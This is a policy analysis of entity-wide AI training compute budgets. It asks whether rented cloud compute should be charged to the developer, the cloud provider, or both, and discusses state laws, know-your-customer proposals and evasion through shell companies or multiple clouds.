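# Who is charged for rented training compute: the cloud provider, the customer or both

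## Compute budgets and the parties to a rented training run

Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, usually over weeks or months. The standard unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used in training, whereas chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). An entity-wide compute budget caps the training compute that one organisation may use across all its training runs in a set period, such as a year. A regulator would keep an account for each organisation and charge each run against it.

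Much frontier training happens on chips that the developer rents from a cloud provider, a company that operates chips and sells their use. Either party could be said to have used the compute, since the developer, as the customer, ordered the run and keeps the model, while the run took place on the provider's chips. The regulator could charge the compute to the customer, to the provider, or to both in full, or divide it between them. Until the regulator chooses, a developer close to its ceiling can rent more chips and argue that the extra training counts against another organisation's budget.

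### A ceiling on the organisation rather than the run

Most compute rules count compute separately for each model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimated that around 20 models exceeded that threshold. A developer that crosses it takes on extra duties but may continue training, and the count restarts from zero for its next model. A company could therefore train ten models in a year at 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP each without crossing the threshold, although it would use 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Under an entity-wide budget of 10 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it would have only 10²⁵ FLOP left.

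Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that rules should target companies, partly because developers have a reason to behave this way. Their sample trigger covers any organisation that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Like a compute budget, the trigger applies to an organisation, but a company that passes $1 billion may keep spending if it takes on additional duties.

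*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by contrast, calls "generic developer-level thresholds" generally undesirable. It objects to customary company metrics that ignore the specifics of the AI industry. A running total of training compute is hardly one of those, so this objection does little to weaken the case for a budget. The report's doubts about training compute itself do apply to a budget. Models that handle different kinds of data need vastly different amounts of compute, better algorithms keep making the numbers obsolete, and compute alone is a weak guide to risk.

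Counting by organisation also changes what should be counted. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which proposes a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on a training run, excludes trial models that people judged inferior and discarded, but includes the training of a larger model that supplied data for a smaller one. This makes sense for describing the model that survives. An organisation's yearly total, however, should include the discarded trials, because they used chips, and should count the larger model's training only in the year it took place, not again as part of the smaller model's.

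The nearest published description of such a budget is the "FLOP cap" in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which limits the operations a researcher or developer may use in a period and resets at regular intervals. The paper also describes a "hardware cap", which limits the capacity of the machines, and estimates how many past algorithmic innovations would have stayed within each cap. A hardware cap is looser in one respect, because a developer can run the same machines for longer. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, used a hardware measure for another purpose. It required reports on large computing clusters, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that this requirement applied to possessing a cluster, whether or not the owner trained models on it.

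International proposals mostly limit training runs and machines too. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them. Four set thresholds for total training compute, compute used after the main training phase, or processing speed. The limits on training compute above which a treaty would prohibit training range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. None of the thresholds applies to an organisation's total compute for a year.

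Proposals from the second half of 2026 come closer, because they limit what a company does with all of its compute. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a company might have to devote at least 70% of its compute to serving outside customers and 25% to safety work whose results it publishes, leaving 5% for everything else. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) would have each company log all the compute it uses and submit the breakdown to an outside auditor. The blog version of that proposal (Larsen and Dean, 2026) models a 15% cap from January 2027. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) explains that the cap applies to the percentage of compute that goes into making models more capable.

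If a company doubles its stock of chips, a 15% cap lets it double the research that the cap is meant to restrain, while a budget of 10 × 10²⁵ FLOP stays the same. To calculate the percentage, somebody has to decide whether rented chips are part of "the company's compute". Dean and Larsen emphasize who uses the chips. They also list "external compute" among the ways a disclosure could unintentionally mislead, and recommend that companies state explicitly that they are not doing this.

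No government appears to have an entity-wide training budget in force. In December 2026 ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* still treated limits on compute as a scenario, one of "countless proposals" for slowing AI. No published proposal seems to work out in detail whose budget a rented run counts against. The material for an answer comes from rules with other aims: regulatory thresholds, accounting standards for leases and emissions, and export controls such as the US rule of November 2026 on renting computing power to Chinese companies, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes. The drafters of those rules were not considering training budgets, so any position on budgets drawn from the rules is an inference.

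### How to count a run

The compute of a training run is the product of four numbers:

C = N × F × u × t

Here N is the number of chips, F is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, u is utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic, and t is the length of the run in seconds. Utilisation is always below 1 because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

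Take 20,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, running at 40% utilisation for 90 days. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so

C = 20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A rental of this size is realistic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which explains how the research organisation estimates each large developer's computing power, records that xAI worked with Oracle in 2024 to train its Grok 2 model on 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It gives the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers. The chip runs at about half that speed with 16-bit numbers, which are more precise but slower to process. This is roughly the 10¹⁵ operations per second used in the example. A regulator who used the 8-bit speed for a 16-bit run, and left utilisation at 40%, would overstate the total by a factor of two.

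The weak point in the calculation is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. At 30% the same run comes to 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and at 50% to 7.8 × 10²⁵, a difference of nearly a third of a yearly budget of 10 × 10²⁵. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), a proposal to make cloud companies check who their large customers are, argues that a cloud provider can easily identify a customer's accumulated FLOP because it bills for chips by the hour. The bill for the example would indeed show 43.2 million chip-hours, which, multiplied by the chips' peak speed, gives a maximum of about 15.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The real total is 40% of that maximum, but the provider cannot work it out from the bill, which does not include the utilisation rate.

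A compute budget also has to specify which operations count as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan collect several hard cases: compute spent generating artificial training data, runs that fail and restart from an earlier saved state, experimental techniques that turn out to add nothing, and models that go on learning after release. The budget's rules must cover all of these even when the developer owns every chip, and renting complicates some of them further. If the cloud provider's hardware breaks down and the customer has to repeat a week of training, the repeated week is real computation, but it is not obvious that it should count against the customer's allowance.

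### Who owns the chips and who uses them

In the simplest rental, one company owns the chips, houses them and sells time on them to another, but more parties may be involved. The chip owner holds title to the hardware, sometimes jointly with others. Epoch AI, in the notes to its database of chip owners, mentions data-centre developers and outside investors who own hardware with a technology company, often through a company set up for the purpose. The data-centre operator runs the building, including its power and cooling. The cloud provider operates the chips and sells their use, and may or may not own them. A reseller rents capacity and then rents it to someone else, as Microsoft does with some of the capacity it obtains from smaller AI clouds. The customer is the organisation the training run is for. An investor may have paid for the chips or may hold a stake in the customer, and some cloud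 providers invest in the developers they serve.

The largest AI developers own little of the compute they use. Epoch AI's documentation of September 2026 covers five of them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Cloud partners own virtually all of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. OpenAI relies mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and the AI cloud company CoreWeave. Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google in 2025 and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026. The other three laboratories typically use compute that their parent companies own and allocate to them. A budget that counted only training on an organisation's own chips would therefore record almost nothing for OpenAI and Anthropic, although it would presumably be meant to restrain them.

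The same company can also be both a provider and a customer. Google owns chips, trains its own models on them and rents capacity to Anthropic. It has also agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX from October 2026. SpaceX agreed in May 2026 to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, while SpaceXAI trains its own models on the remaining chips. Meta has a very large fleet of its own and has signed deals to rent more capacity from Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius. So "cloud provider" and "developer" are roles in a particular transaction, and a regulator could not sort companies into two lists with a separate rule for each.

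For purely statistical reasons, Epoch AI attributes rented compute in two ways. Its database of owners lists compute that a laboratory rents from a cloud company under the cloud company. Its newer database of users lists the same compute under the laboratory and subtracts it from what is available to the cloud company's own researchers. The two databases are consistent because one describes who controls the world's AI chips and the other describes who can use them. A training budget with a single account for each organisation can't record control and use separately.

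Even Epoch's user database includes cases where it is unclear who counts as the user. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for their own cloud customers. Anthropic pays for the compute and records all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the compute and recorded only 20% of the revenue. Epoch follows the companies' accounting and estimates that this choice may change its figures by around 10 to 25%. A training budget would exclude this compute, which is used to answer users' requests, but the same difficulty applies more generally. The machines do much the same work under Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements, so whose compute it is depends on the contract.

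Epoch's figures show who owns the hardware and who can use it, but not how many FLOP of training anyone carried out in a year. They combine research with the running of finished models, and they measure the capacity available to a developer, including idle chips.

### Developer A and cloud provider P

A small example lets readers compare the rules on the same numbers. Developer A trains some models on its own chips and rents compute for the 90-day run above from cloud provider P. P also has a laboratory that trains models on P's chips. Each company has the same yearly compute budget, B. S is the compute an organisation uses for its own training on its own chips, and R is the compute A rents from P.

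| Quantity | Symbol | Amount (× 10²⁵ FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly budget of each company | B | 10 |
| A's training on its own chips | S_A | 6.0 |
| P's training on its own chips | S_P | 5.0 |
| The run that A rents from P | R | 6.2 |
| Real use by both companies | S_A + S_P + R | 17.2 |

The amounts in the table are low for the end of 2026. David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to the Trump administration, associates leading models with roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). If he is right, training one such model would take ten times B. However, multiplying every amount by the same factor would not change the comparison.

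The example is also a simple case. P owns and operates the chips, supplies only the machines and leaves the training to A. Neither company holds shares in the other, no reseller is involved, the run begins and ends within one budget year, and both accept 6.2 × 10²⁵ as the correct measurement. Most of these assumptions fail in real contracts, sometimes several at once.

Let x be the share of R that the regulator charges to A, and y the share it charges to P. The two accounts are then

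A's account = S_A + xR

P's account = S_P + yR

The customer rule sets x = 1 and y = 0, and the provider rule sets x = 0 and y = 1. Under the double-charge rule, both are 1. Under a split rule, x and y are fractions that add up to 1, and either the regulator fixes them in advance or A and P negotiate them.

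## The case for charging the customer

Under the customer rule, the regulator charges developer A for all the training that A orders, wherever the chips are. In the example, A's account comes to 6.0 + 6.2 = 12.2 (all amounts are in units of 10²⁵ FLOP), which is over its budget of 10. Cloud provider P's account is 5.0. The two accounts total 17.2, which is the amount of training that took place.

The main argument for the customer rule is that only A can choose what to give up. A must either rent only 4.0, which means stopping the 20,000 chips after about 58 days instead of 90, or cancel 2.2 of the training planned for its own chips. A decided how large the model would be and how long to train it, and it knows which of its projects matters least. P can refuse to rent out machines, but it does not control the experiments in A's own data centre.

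A also keeps the trained model's weights, the numbers learned in training, after the rental ends and P rents the chips to somebody else. If the budget is meant to slow the growth of any one organisation's AI capability, it makes sense to charge the organisation whose capability has grown.

Finally, A cannot change its total by rearranging its suppliers. If it rents from n clouds, its account is

A's account = S_A + R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ

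so renting 2.0, 2.0 and 2.2 from three clouds still gives 12.2. Nor does ownership of the chips matter. Suppose A sold its own machines to P and rented them back. S_A would fall from 6.0 to zero, the rented amount would rise from 6.2 to 12.2, and the account would stay the same. Under the customer rule, a developer that rents nearly everything can therefore do as much training as one that uses its parent company's chips.

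### Rules that already look to whoever commissions a model

The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider" (here "model provider", to distinguish it from the cloud provider), which means whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), if company B develops a model for company A, and A places it on the market, A is the model provider. For a consortium, the model provider appears to be the coordinator in most cases.

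These guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that they apply only to the AI Act. A compute budget would therefore have to include the principle in its own rules. If it did, A would be responsible for a run that B carried out on A's behalf, which is the customer rule.

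Two parts of the EU approach would need changing first. It depends on a model being placed on the market, but a developer may use a model only in its own research, and that training should still count against a budget. Even if the developer later releases the model, it may do so months after the regulator needed to know whose account to charge. The treatment of consortia would also need to change. If five companies train a model together and the regulator charges the whole run to the coordinator, the other four get the model without using any of their allowance. The companies would naturally choose the member with the most allowance left as coordinator.

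In the United States, the $1 billion spending trigger suggested by Ball and Ramakrishnan comes closest to the customer rule. It does not mention who owns the chips, but in most rentals it would seem to apply to the customer rather than the provider, because A's payments to P are part of what A spends on developing AI, while P buys chips to rent them out. This is an inference from how a spending test works, and it shows only who would fall under the proposed rules.

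New York briefly had a test that was closer to a running total of compute. The first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applied to anyone who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on compute for training such models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). This kind of test is easy to apply to rented compute because the customer's cloud invoices show what it spent. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly values all training compute at the market price of cloud computing, so a developer with its own chips would reach the $100 million threshold with the same amount of compute as one that rents. New York's legislature dropped its spending test before the law took effect. The amended act instead looks at whether a developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million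 in revenue in the previous year, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

### Three state laws and the contractor question

California, New York and Illinois now have very similar laws on frontier AI. California's governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The laws require developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, but they don't limit how much anyone may train.

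All three apply to a "frontier developer" and set the threshold for a frontier model at more than 10²⁶ operations, which is 10 in the units of the example. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the threshold definitions "materially identical". But the three differ in some ways for a client that hires a contractor to train its model.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
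| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is a frontier developer | Whoever trained a frontier model or "initiated" its training, and used or intends to use the required compute | Same as California | Whoever trains a frontier model or "initiates" its training with the required compute |
| Does a contractor's run count for the client? | Probably, but the text does not settle it | Probably, but the text does not settle it | Yes, on the most natural reading |
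| What affiliates share | Revenue, for the $500 million test | Same as California | Same as California |
| Can several companies count as one "person"? | The act's list of definitions does not include "person" | Yes, if they act in concert | Yes, if they act in concert |
| Contractors | Not in the definitions | Not in the definitions | Only in the clause on audits |

The word "initiated" is ambiguous. It could mean "commissioned", which would make a client that orders a model from a contractor a frontier developer, or "started", which would cover a company whose training run is still under way. The California and New York definitions also require that the person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power, and "intends to use" fits an unfinished run well. If "initiated" means "started", a client counts only if paying for a contractor's machines is a way of using them, and neither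 law addresses whether it is.

The definition of a developer in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) leaves out this second condition. It uses computing power to describe the training and doesn't require the person to have used that power, so a client that orders the training fits more easily. The act requires the annual audit to cover the people responsible for internal controls among the developer's contractors as well as its employees, but the definition of a developer doesn't mention contractors.

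A contractor that carries out the run has also "trained" the model in the ordinary sense of the word, so client and contractor could both be frontier developers of the same model. That does little harm in a disclosure law, because each can publish a report. In a compute budget, the same definition would charge 6.2 twice. A legislature that wanted the customer rule would have to add to the definition that a run counts only for the party that ordered it.

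A cloud provider that supplies only machines is probably outside all three laws. The New York act leaves out companies that only use, license or host models developed by others, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Hosting a finished model differs somewhat from renting out chips for training, but P did not train the model or order its training, so on this reading the act would presumably leave P out too.

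A budget that charges the customer has less trouble with modified models, since each company is charged for the training it orders and nobody has to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. The Illinois senate also considered who should be responsible for a modified model. At one stage, its bill had two sentences under which an unaffiliated company that modified a frontier model could be the frontier developer of the new version, while the original developer would not be. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) deleted both sentences. The senate adopted that amendment on 21 May 2026, and the house then passed the bill without any recorded changes, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The final act leaves the question open, whereas the EU guidelines have a test based on one third of the original model's training compute.

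California may yet clarify its wording, since its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the act's definitions. Under the act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the department must consider whether a company can tell before training begins that the law will apply to it, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A customer rule does well on the first two criteria because a developer knows what it is about to order. The third is harder to meet, as the use of shell companies shows.

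### Shell customers

The customer rule limits each customer, but creating another customer is easy. Suppose A does the planned 6.0 of training on its own chips and sets up two companies that each rent a 6.2 run from P.

| Account | Charge | Budget | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6.0 | 10 | Passes |
| First shell company | 6.2 | 10 | Passes |
| Second shell company | 6.2 | 10 | Passes |
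| Real use for A's benefit | 18.4 | | |

A has used 18.4 and no account is over its limit. If A and both companies used their full budgets, the total would be 30, and every further shell company would add 10. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the 43.2 million chip-hours of a single run cost about $86 million, so the comparatively negligible cost of registering a company would hardly deter anyone.

The shells could also train a single model between them. The first could train it with 6.2 and pass the weights to the second, which could train it further with another 6.2. A would end up with one model trained on 12.4, more than its whole yearly budget. A threshold for individual models might work better here than the budget. The three state laws add the compute used for later modifications to that of the original run, so the finished model would seem to exceed their threshold of 10 even though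 each shell stayed below it.

The obvious reply is to give a corporate group one budget. The three state laws contain a suitable definition of an affiliate, as anyone who controls a company, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through intermediaries. If the regulator adds the three accounts together, the group's charge is 18.4, which is 8.4 over its budget. But the states use this definition only to add up revenue, so a budget would have to extend it to compute. It would also have to define "control", which is missing from all three lists of definitions. Almost any definition would cover a wholly owned shell, but it would be harder to decide whether A controls a company in which it holds 30% and appoints some of the directors.

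New York and Illinois offer a second way to combine the accounts, because both laws allow a "person" to be a group of persons acting in concert. A regulator could argue that A and its two shells form such a group if they share staff, code and money, even if A's lawyers have arranged the shares so that A controls neither company. However, the regulator would have to prove the coordination. The phrase is also only the last item in a long list of organisations that count as a person, and neither legislature seems to have written it with shell companies in mind.

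Either method depends on finding out who owns a company. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large frontier developer must file an ownership statement. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who holds a stake of at least 5% or held one in the previous five years. If either is publicly traded, the statement need only list owners of 50% or more. Illinois has the same requirement, except that the statement must be renewed every year instead of every two years.

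This would help with honest companies more than with shells. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, have to file. A shell has almost no revenue of its own, so the state can tell that it should have filed only if the state already knows about its link to A, which is what the filing would reveal. Each shell's run of 6.2 is also below the threshold for a frontier model. Even for companies that clearly must file, the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed. Over a 90-day run, the daily penalties total $90,000, about 0.1% of the assumed rent. A budget would need disclosure from every customer that rents a large amount of compute, whatever its revenue, and a penalty related to the value of the run.

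Exemptions could have much the same effect as shells. New York's act does not apply to Empire AI, a research consortium, or to accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. If a compute budget copied these exemptions, a university could rent the compute for a 6.2 run without the run appearing in any account, then share the weights with a company that had paid for the project.

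### Companies that join forces later

Adding affiliates' accounts together works only if the companies are affiliates when the regulator does the sum. Suppose a startup, D, has its own founders and investors and rents compute for a 6.2 run in the spring. A uses 6.0 of training compute on its own chips. Both are well within their budgets, and neither is a shell company. In the autumn, A buys D.

The regulator could combine the accounts from the date of the merger and leave earlier training on the account it was charged to. A would then own both sets of models with only 6.0 on its account, and could use its remaining 4.0 to improve D's model. The regulator could instead add D's past training to A's account, but the new total of 12.2 would put A over its budget because of a run that was legal when D ordered it. A fairer version might subtract the excess of 2.2 from A's budget for the following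 year, leaving 7.8. But if the regulator counted only the current year's training, the companies could avoid this by delaying the merger until January, when both accounts return to zero. To prevent that, the rule would have to go back several years, much as the state disclosure rules do for former owners.

Sharing weights is harder to deal with because it does not require a merger. D could license its model to A for a fee. If the regulator charged each licensee for the compute used to train the model, ten licensees would be charged a total of 62 for a run that used 6.2. If it charged licensees nothing, A could use the model without drawing on its allowance. This weakens the argument that the customer should be charged because it gains the capability. The customer rule charges whoever ordered the training, but someone else may end up with the weights.

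An agreement made before the training is easier to handle. If D has promised A the weights in advance, A has in effect had the model developed, and the regulator can treat A as the customer even if A owns no part of D. The EU's approach is more useful here than a definition of affiliates, because it depends on who commissioned the work and not on who owns the company that did it. The regulator would need to see the contract, and might have to infer an unwritten one from A's payments to D. If D is a startup that trains a model only in the hope that a larger company will buy it, there is no agreement, and A could still buy the model without being charged for the compute. A would take some risk, however, because it couldn't be sure that D would sell.

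### Customers outside the regulator's reach

A further objection is that the customer may have no account to charge. If A, a foreign company with no budget under the regulator's rules, rents the same 6.2 run from P, a domestic cloud provider, P's account still shows 5.0 even though its chips have carried out 11.2 of training. No account records the 6.2.

Part of the answer is to define the budget's reach broadly. New York's act applies to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state. Training on chips in New York would presumably count as developing a model there, whatever the customer's nationality. A national budget could similarly include an account for every customer that trains on domestic chips or sells its models in the country. It could also cover foreign affiliates. The three states' definition of an affiliate has no geographic limit, so under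 that definition a domestic developer could not avoid the budget simply by renting through a subsidiary abroad. US export rules take a related approach by considering a customer's ultimate parent company.

But an account is useful only if the regulator can act against a customer that exceeds the limit. A foreign company with no domestic offices or sales may ignore a fine, and it may refuse to report the training it does at home. Its domestic account could then show 6.2 and pass while its real total was many times higher. The regulator's practical option would be to order P to stop renting to the company. Even that would not work against a foreign developer that trains on foreign chips and does not sell in the country, but this is true whichever party the regulator charges.

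P has no reason of its own to check its customers, since checking can only lose it a sale. Its account is 5.0 and it earns the same rent whether it rents to a developer with plenty of allowance, a developer that has used up its budget, a shell company or a foreign customer.

The regulator could forbid P to rent to anyone without enough allowance left, but that alone would not give P a reason to check the customer's answers closely. In the original example, A has 4.0 remaining. It could book the same 20,000 chips for the same 90 days and tell P that it expects to run them at 25% of peak speed, which would use about 3.9. If the chips then ran at 40%, the run would actually use 6.2. P would bill A the same amount either way, and under the customer rule P's account would also be the same. A duty to check customers would therefore need its own penalties, large enough to outweigh the rent from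 a run of this size.

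## The case for charging the cloud provider

Under the provider rule, the regulator charges a run to the company that operates the chips. P's account comes to 5.0 + 6.2 = 11.2 (in units of 10²⁵ FLOP), which is over its budget of 10. A's account includes only the 6.0 that A used on its own chips, so A passes. The two accounts again add up to 17.2.

Charging P gives it a reason to check on A, which it lacks under the customer rule. Suppose A again tells P that it will run the chips at 25% of peak speed, so P expects its account to reach only 8.9. If the chips actually run at 40%, P goes over its own limit. P would want to measure how hard the chips were working and stop the run after about 72 days, when A had used the last 5.0 of P's budget.

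P could also ask a higher price for chip time that customers use for training. A would then pay for the part of P's allowance it used, and could decide which experiments were worth the money. This partly answers the argument that only A can choose what to give up.

The customer's identity matters much less than under the customer rule. If A sets up two shell companies and each rents a 6.2 run from P, P's account rises to 17.4 whoever owns the shells. If a foreign company with no domestic account rents the run, P's account still rises to 11.2. The regulator doesn't have to trace the owners or collect a fine abroad.

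### Few operators and countable chips

At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days takes about 32,000 chips of the kind in the example. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a paper on cloud companies as regulatory intermediaries, points out that few companies can rent out that many. If these providers were charged, a regulator would have far fewer accounts to audit than if it had to follow every company that might rent from them.

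Large clusters are also hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents from its size and power use. (An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip.) They think the search may become quite difficult below about 100 H100-equivalents. P's 20,000 chips are well within the range an agency could find, and a domestic regulator could also demand reports and examine chip sales.

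Creating another cloud provider costs more than creating another customer, at least for someone who starts without chips. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at around $500,000 in 2025, so 20,000 H100s would have cost roughly $625 million. The provider rule therefore limits total training more firmly than the customer rule does. If ten companies operate all the large clusters in a country and each has a budget of 10, training on those clusters cannot exceed 100, no matter how many customers there are.

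P can also enforce a limit during a training run. A government cannot take back a chip once a company has exported it, but a cloud provider can shut off a customer's access at any time, as Janet Egan and Lennart Heim note in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Heim and colleagues rate closing an account as highly feasible because cloud providers already do it. They say that providers can't yet block a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. Enforcing a budget requires only the power to close accounts, because a budget limits the amount of training and not what the customer trains.

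### Duties to check customers

None of this work proposes the provider rule. Heim and colleagues describe four roles for cloud providers. As securers, they protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they store information about who used how much compute. As verifiers, they check a customer's identity and whether its activity matches what it has declared. In some cases, they would also act as enforcers by restricting or ending a customer's access. Heim and colleagues want these duties to complement rules on AI developers, not replace them.

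They suggest that it could be desirable for cloud providers to prevent or pause runs when a customer's total compute exceeds the amount its approvals permit. This comes close to enforcing a budget, but the limit would be the customer's, and the provider would only apply it. The paper uses the phrase "compute budget" differently, for the amount of computation that a rented cluster makes available to a customer.

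Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal focuses on know-your-customer (KYC) checks adapted from banking. Before a customer crossed a compute threshold, its cloud provider would have to identify the company, its directors and the people who ultimately own or control it. The provider would keep records, report customers that matched a high-risk profile, and cut off any customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. The provider could also use these warnings to watch its own budget, but in the proposal their only purpose is to signal when to check a customer.

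The banking history that Egan and Heim recount is some evidence for adding a charge to such duties. US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. A duty to check may therefore achieve little until neglecting it has consequences. But a large enough fine could deter neglect without charging any compute to P, so the history supports penalties for P more directly than it supports the provider rule.

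The United States began to impose duties of this kind in 2023 and divided them by the customer's location. Under that year's executive order on AI, domestic developers had to report their own large training runs, while cloud providers had to report runs by foreign customers. In early 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed rules to implement this. The rules would also have required US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer. The government has since revoked the 2023 order, although the identity checks were also based on a 2021 order on malicious cyber activity. The division made practical sense because a regulator can question a domestic developer directly but may have to rely on the cloud provider for information about a foreign one. A budget could likewise charge the provider only when the regulator cannot reach the customer.

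### Treaty limits on training and on chips

The MIRI draft places its obligations on governments. Under Article IV, a government must not carry out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP or permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. A's rented run is 62 times that limit. If A and P are both in the same country, their government has broken the treaty whichever of them "conducted" the run. The draft therefore doesn't need a rule for choosing between the developer and the operator, but a national law that put the treaty into effect would need one.

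The draft's controls apply mostly where the chips are. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from US and Chinese inspectors who are present at the training facility. Article V requires governments to place any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so limiting the size of unmonitored clusters makes it slow to exceed the training limit in secret. A government would presumably have to pass many of these duties on to companies like P. In that respect the draft resembles the provider rule, but it limits each run instead of charging P for the year's total.

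An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would create a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. It borrows principles from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, both agreements between governments. Such drafts are a good precedent for inspecting the operator's premises, but a weaker one for charging the operator for its customers' training.

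### Renting from three clouds

The provider rule limits each cloud provider but not a customer that uses several. Suppose three providers each train 3.0 for themselves, and A rents a 6.2 run from each.

| Account | Own training | Rented to A | Charge | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First cloud | 3.0 | 6.2 | 9.2 | Passes |
| Second cloud | 3.0 | 6.2 | 9.2 | Passes |
| Third cloud | 3.0 | 6.2 | 9.2 | Passes |
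| A | 6.0 | | 6.0 | Passes |

A has trained with 18.6 of rented compute, none of it charged to A. Including its own chips, it has used 24.6, almost two and a half times its budget. The four accounts add up to 33.6, exactly the amount of training that took place, so an auditor would find nothing missing.

In general, the most that A can rent from n clouds is the sum of what their own training leaves in their budgets:

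(B − S₁) + (B − S₂) + … + (B − Sₙ)

With the three clouds above, the limit is 21. A fourth cloud of the same kind would raise it to 28.

A could train one model across the three data centres without linking them. It could train for 90 days in the first cloud, copy the weights to the second and continue there, then finish in the third. This would take 270 days, which fits within one budget year. The arrangement would not look suspicious, because OpenAI and Anthropic already use several suppliers each. Under the provider rule, a developer could exceed its budget by continuing to buy compute as it does now.

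Heim and colleagues thought it would be difficult for a developer to get around thresholds for individual models by splitting training across cloud providers. Each new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the government sets its threshold slightly above the current generation, they argue, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep every part of the next model's training below it, and few are large enough.

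This reply is weaker for a budget. The number of clouds A needs depends on how much it wants to train and how much allowance each cloud has left. At 7.0 per cloud, A needs three clouds for 18.6 and fifteen for 100. So the provider rule would stop a developer that wanted ten times its budget more reliably than one that wanted twice its budget. Most evasion would probably involve the smaller excess, because a developer near its limit could gain a great deal from one or two extra runs.

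Cloud providers could instead compare their customers. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers exchange information securely, and say that they should estimate a customer's speed as well as its total. At the speed in the example, A would use about 25 in a full year, so each provider could see that A would pass 10 if it continued. But an honest customer that rents once and stops after 90 days would look the same. To tell them apart, the providers would have to know about each other's rentals. Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors, but they mention private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists.

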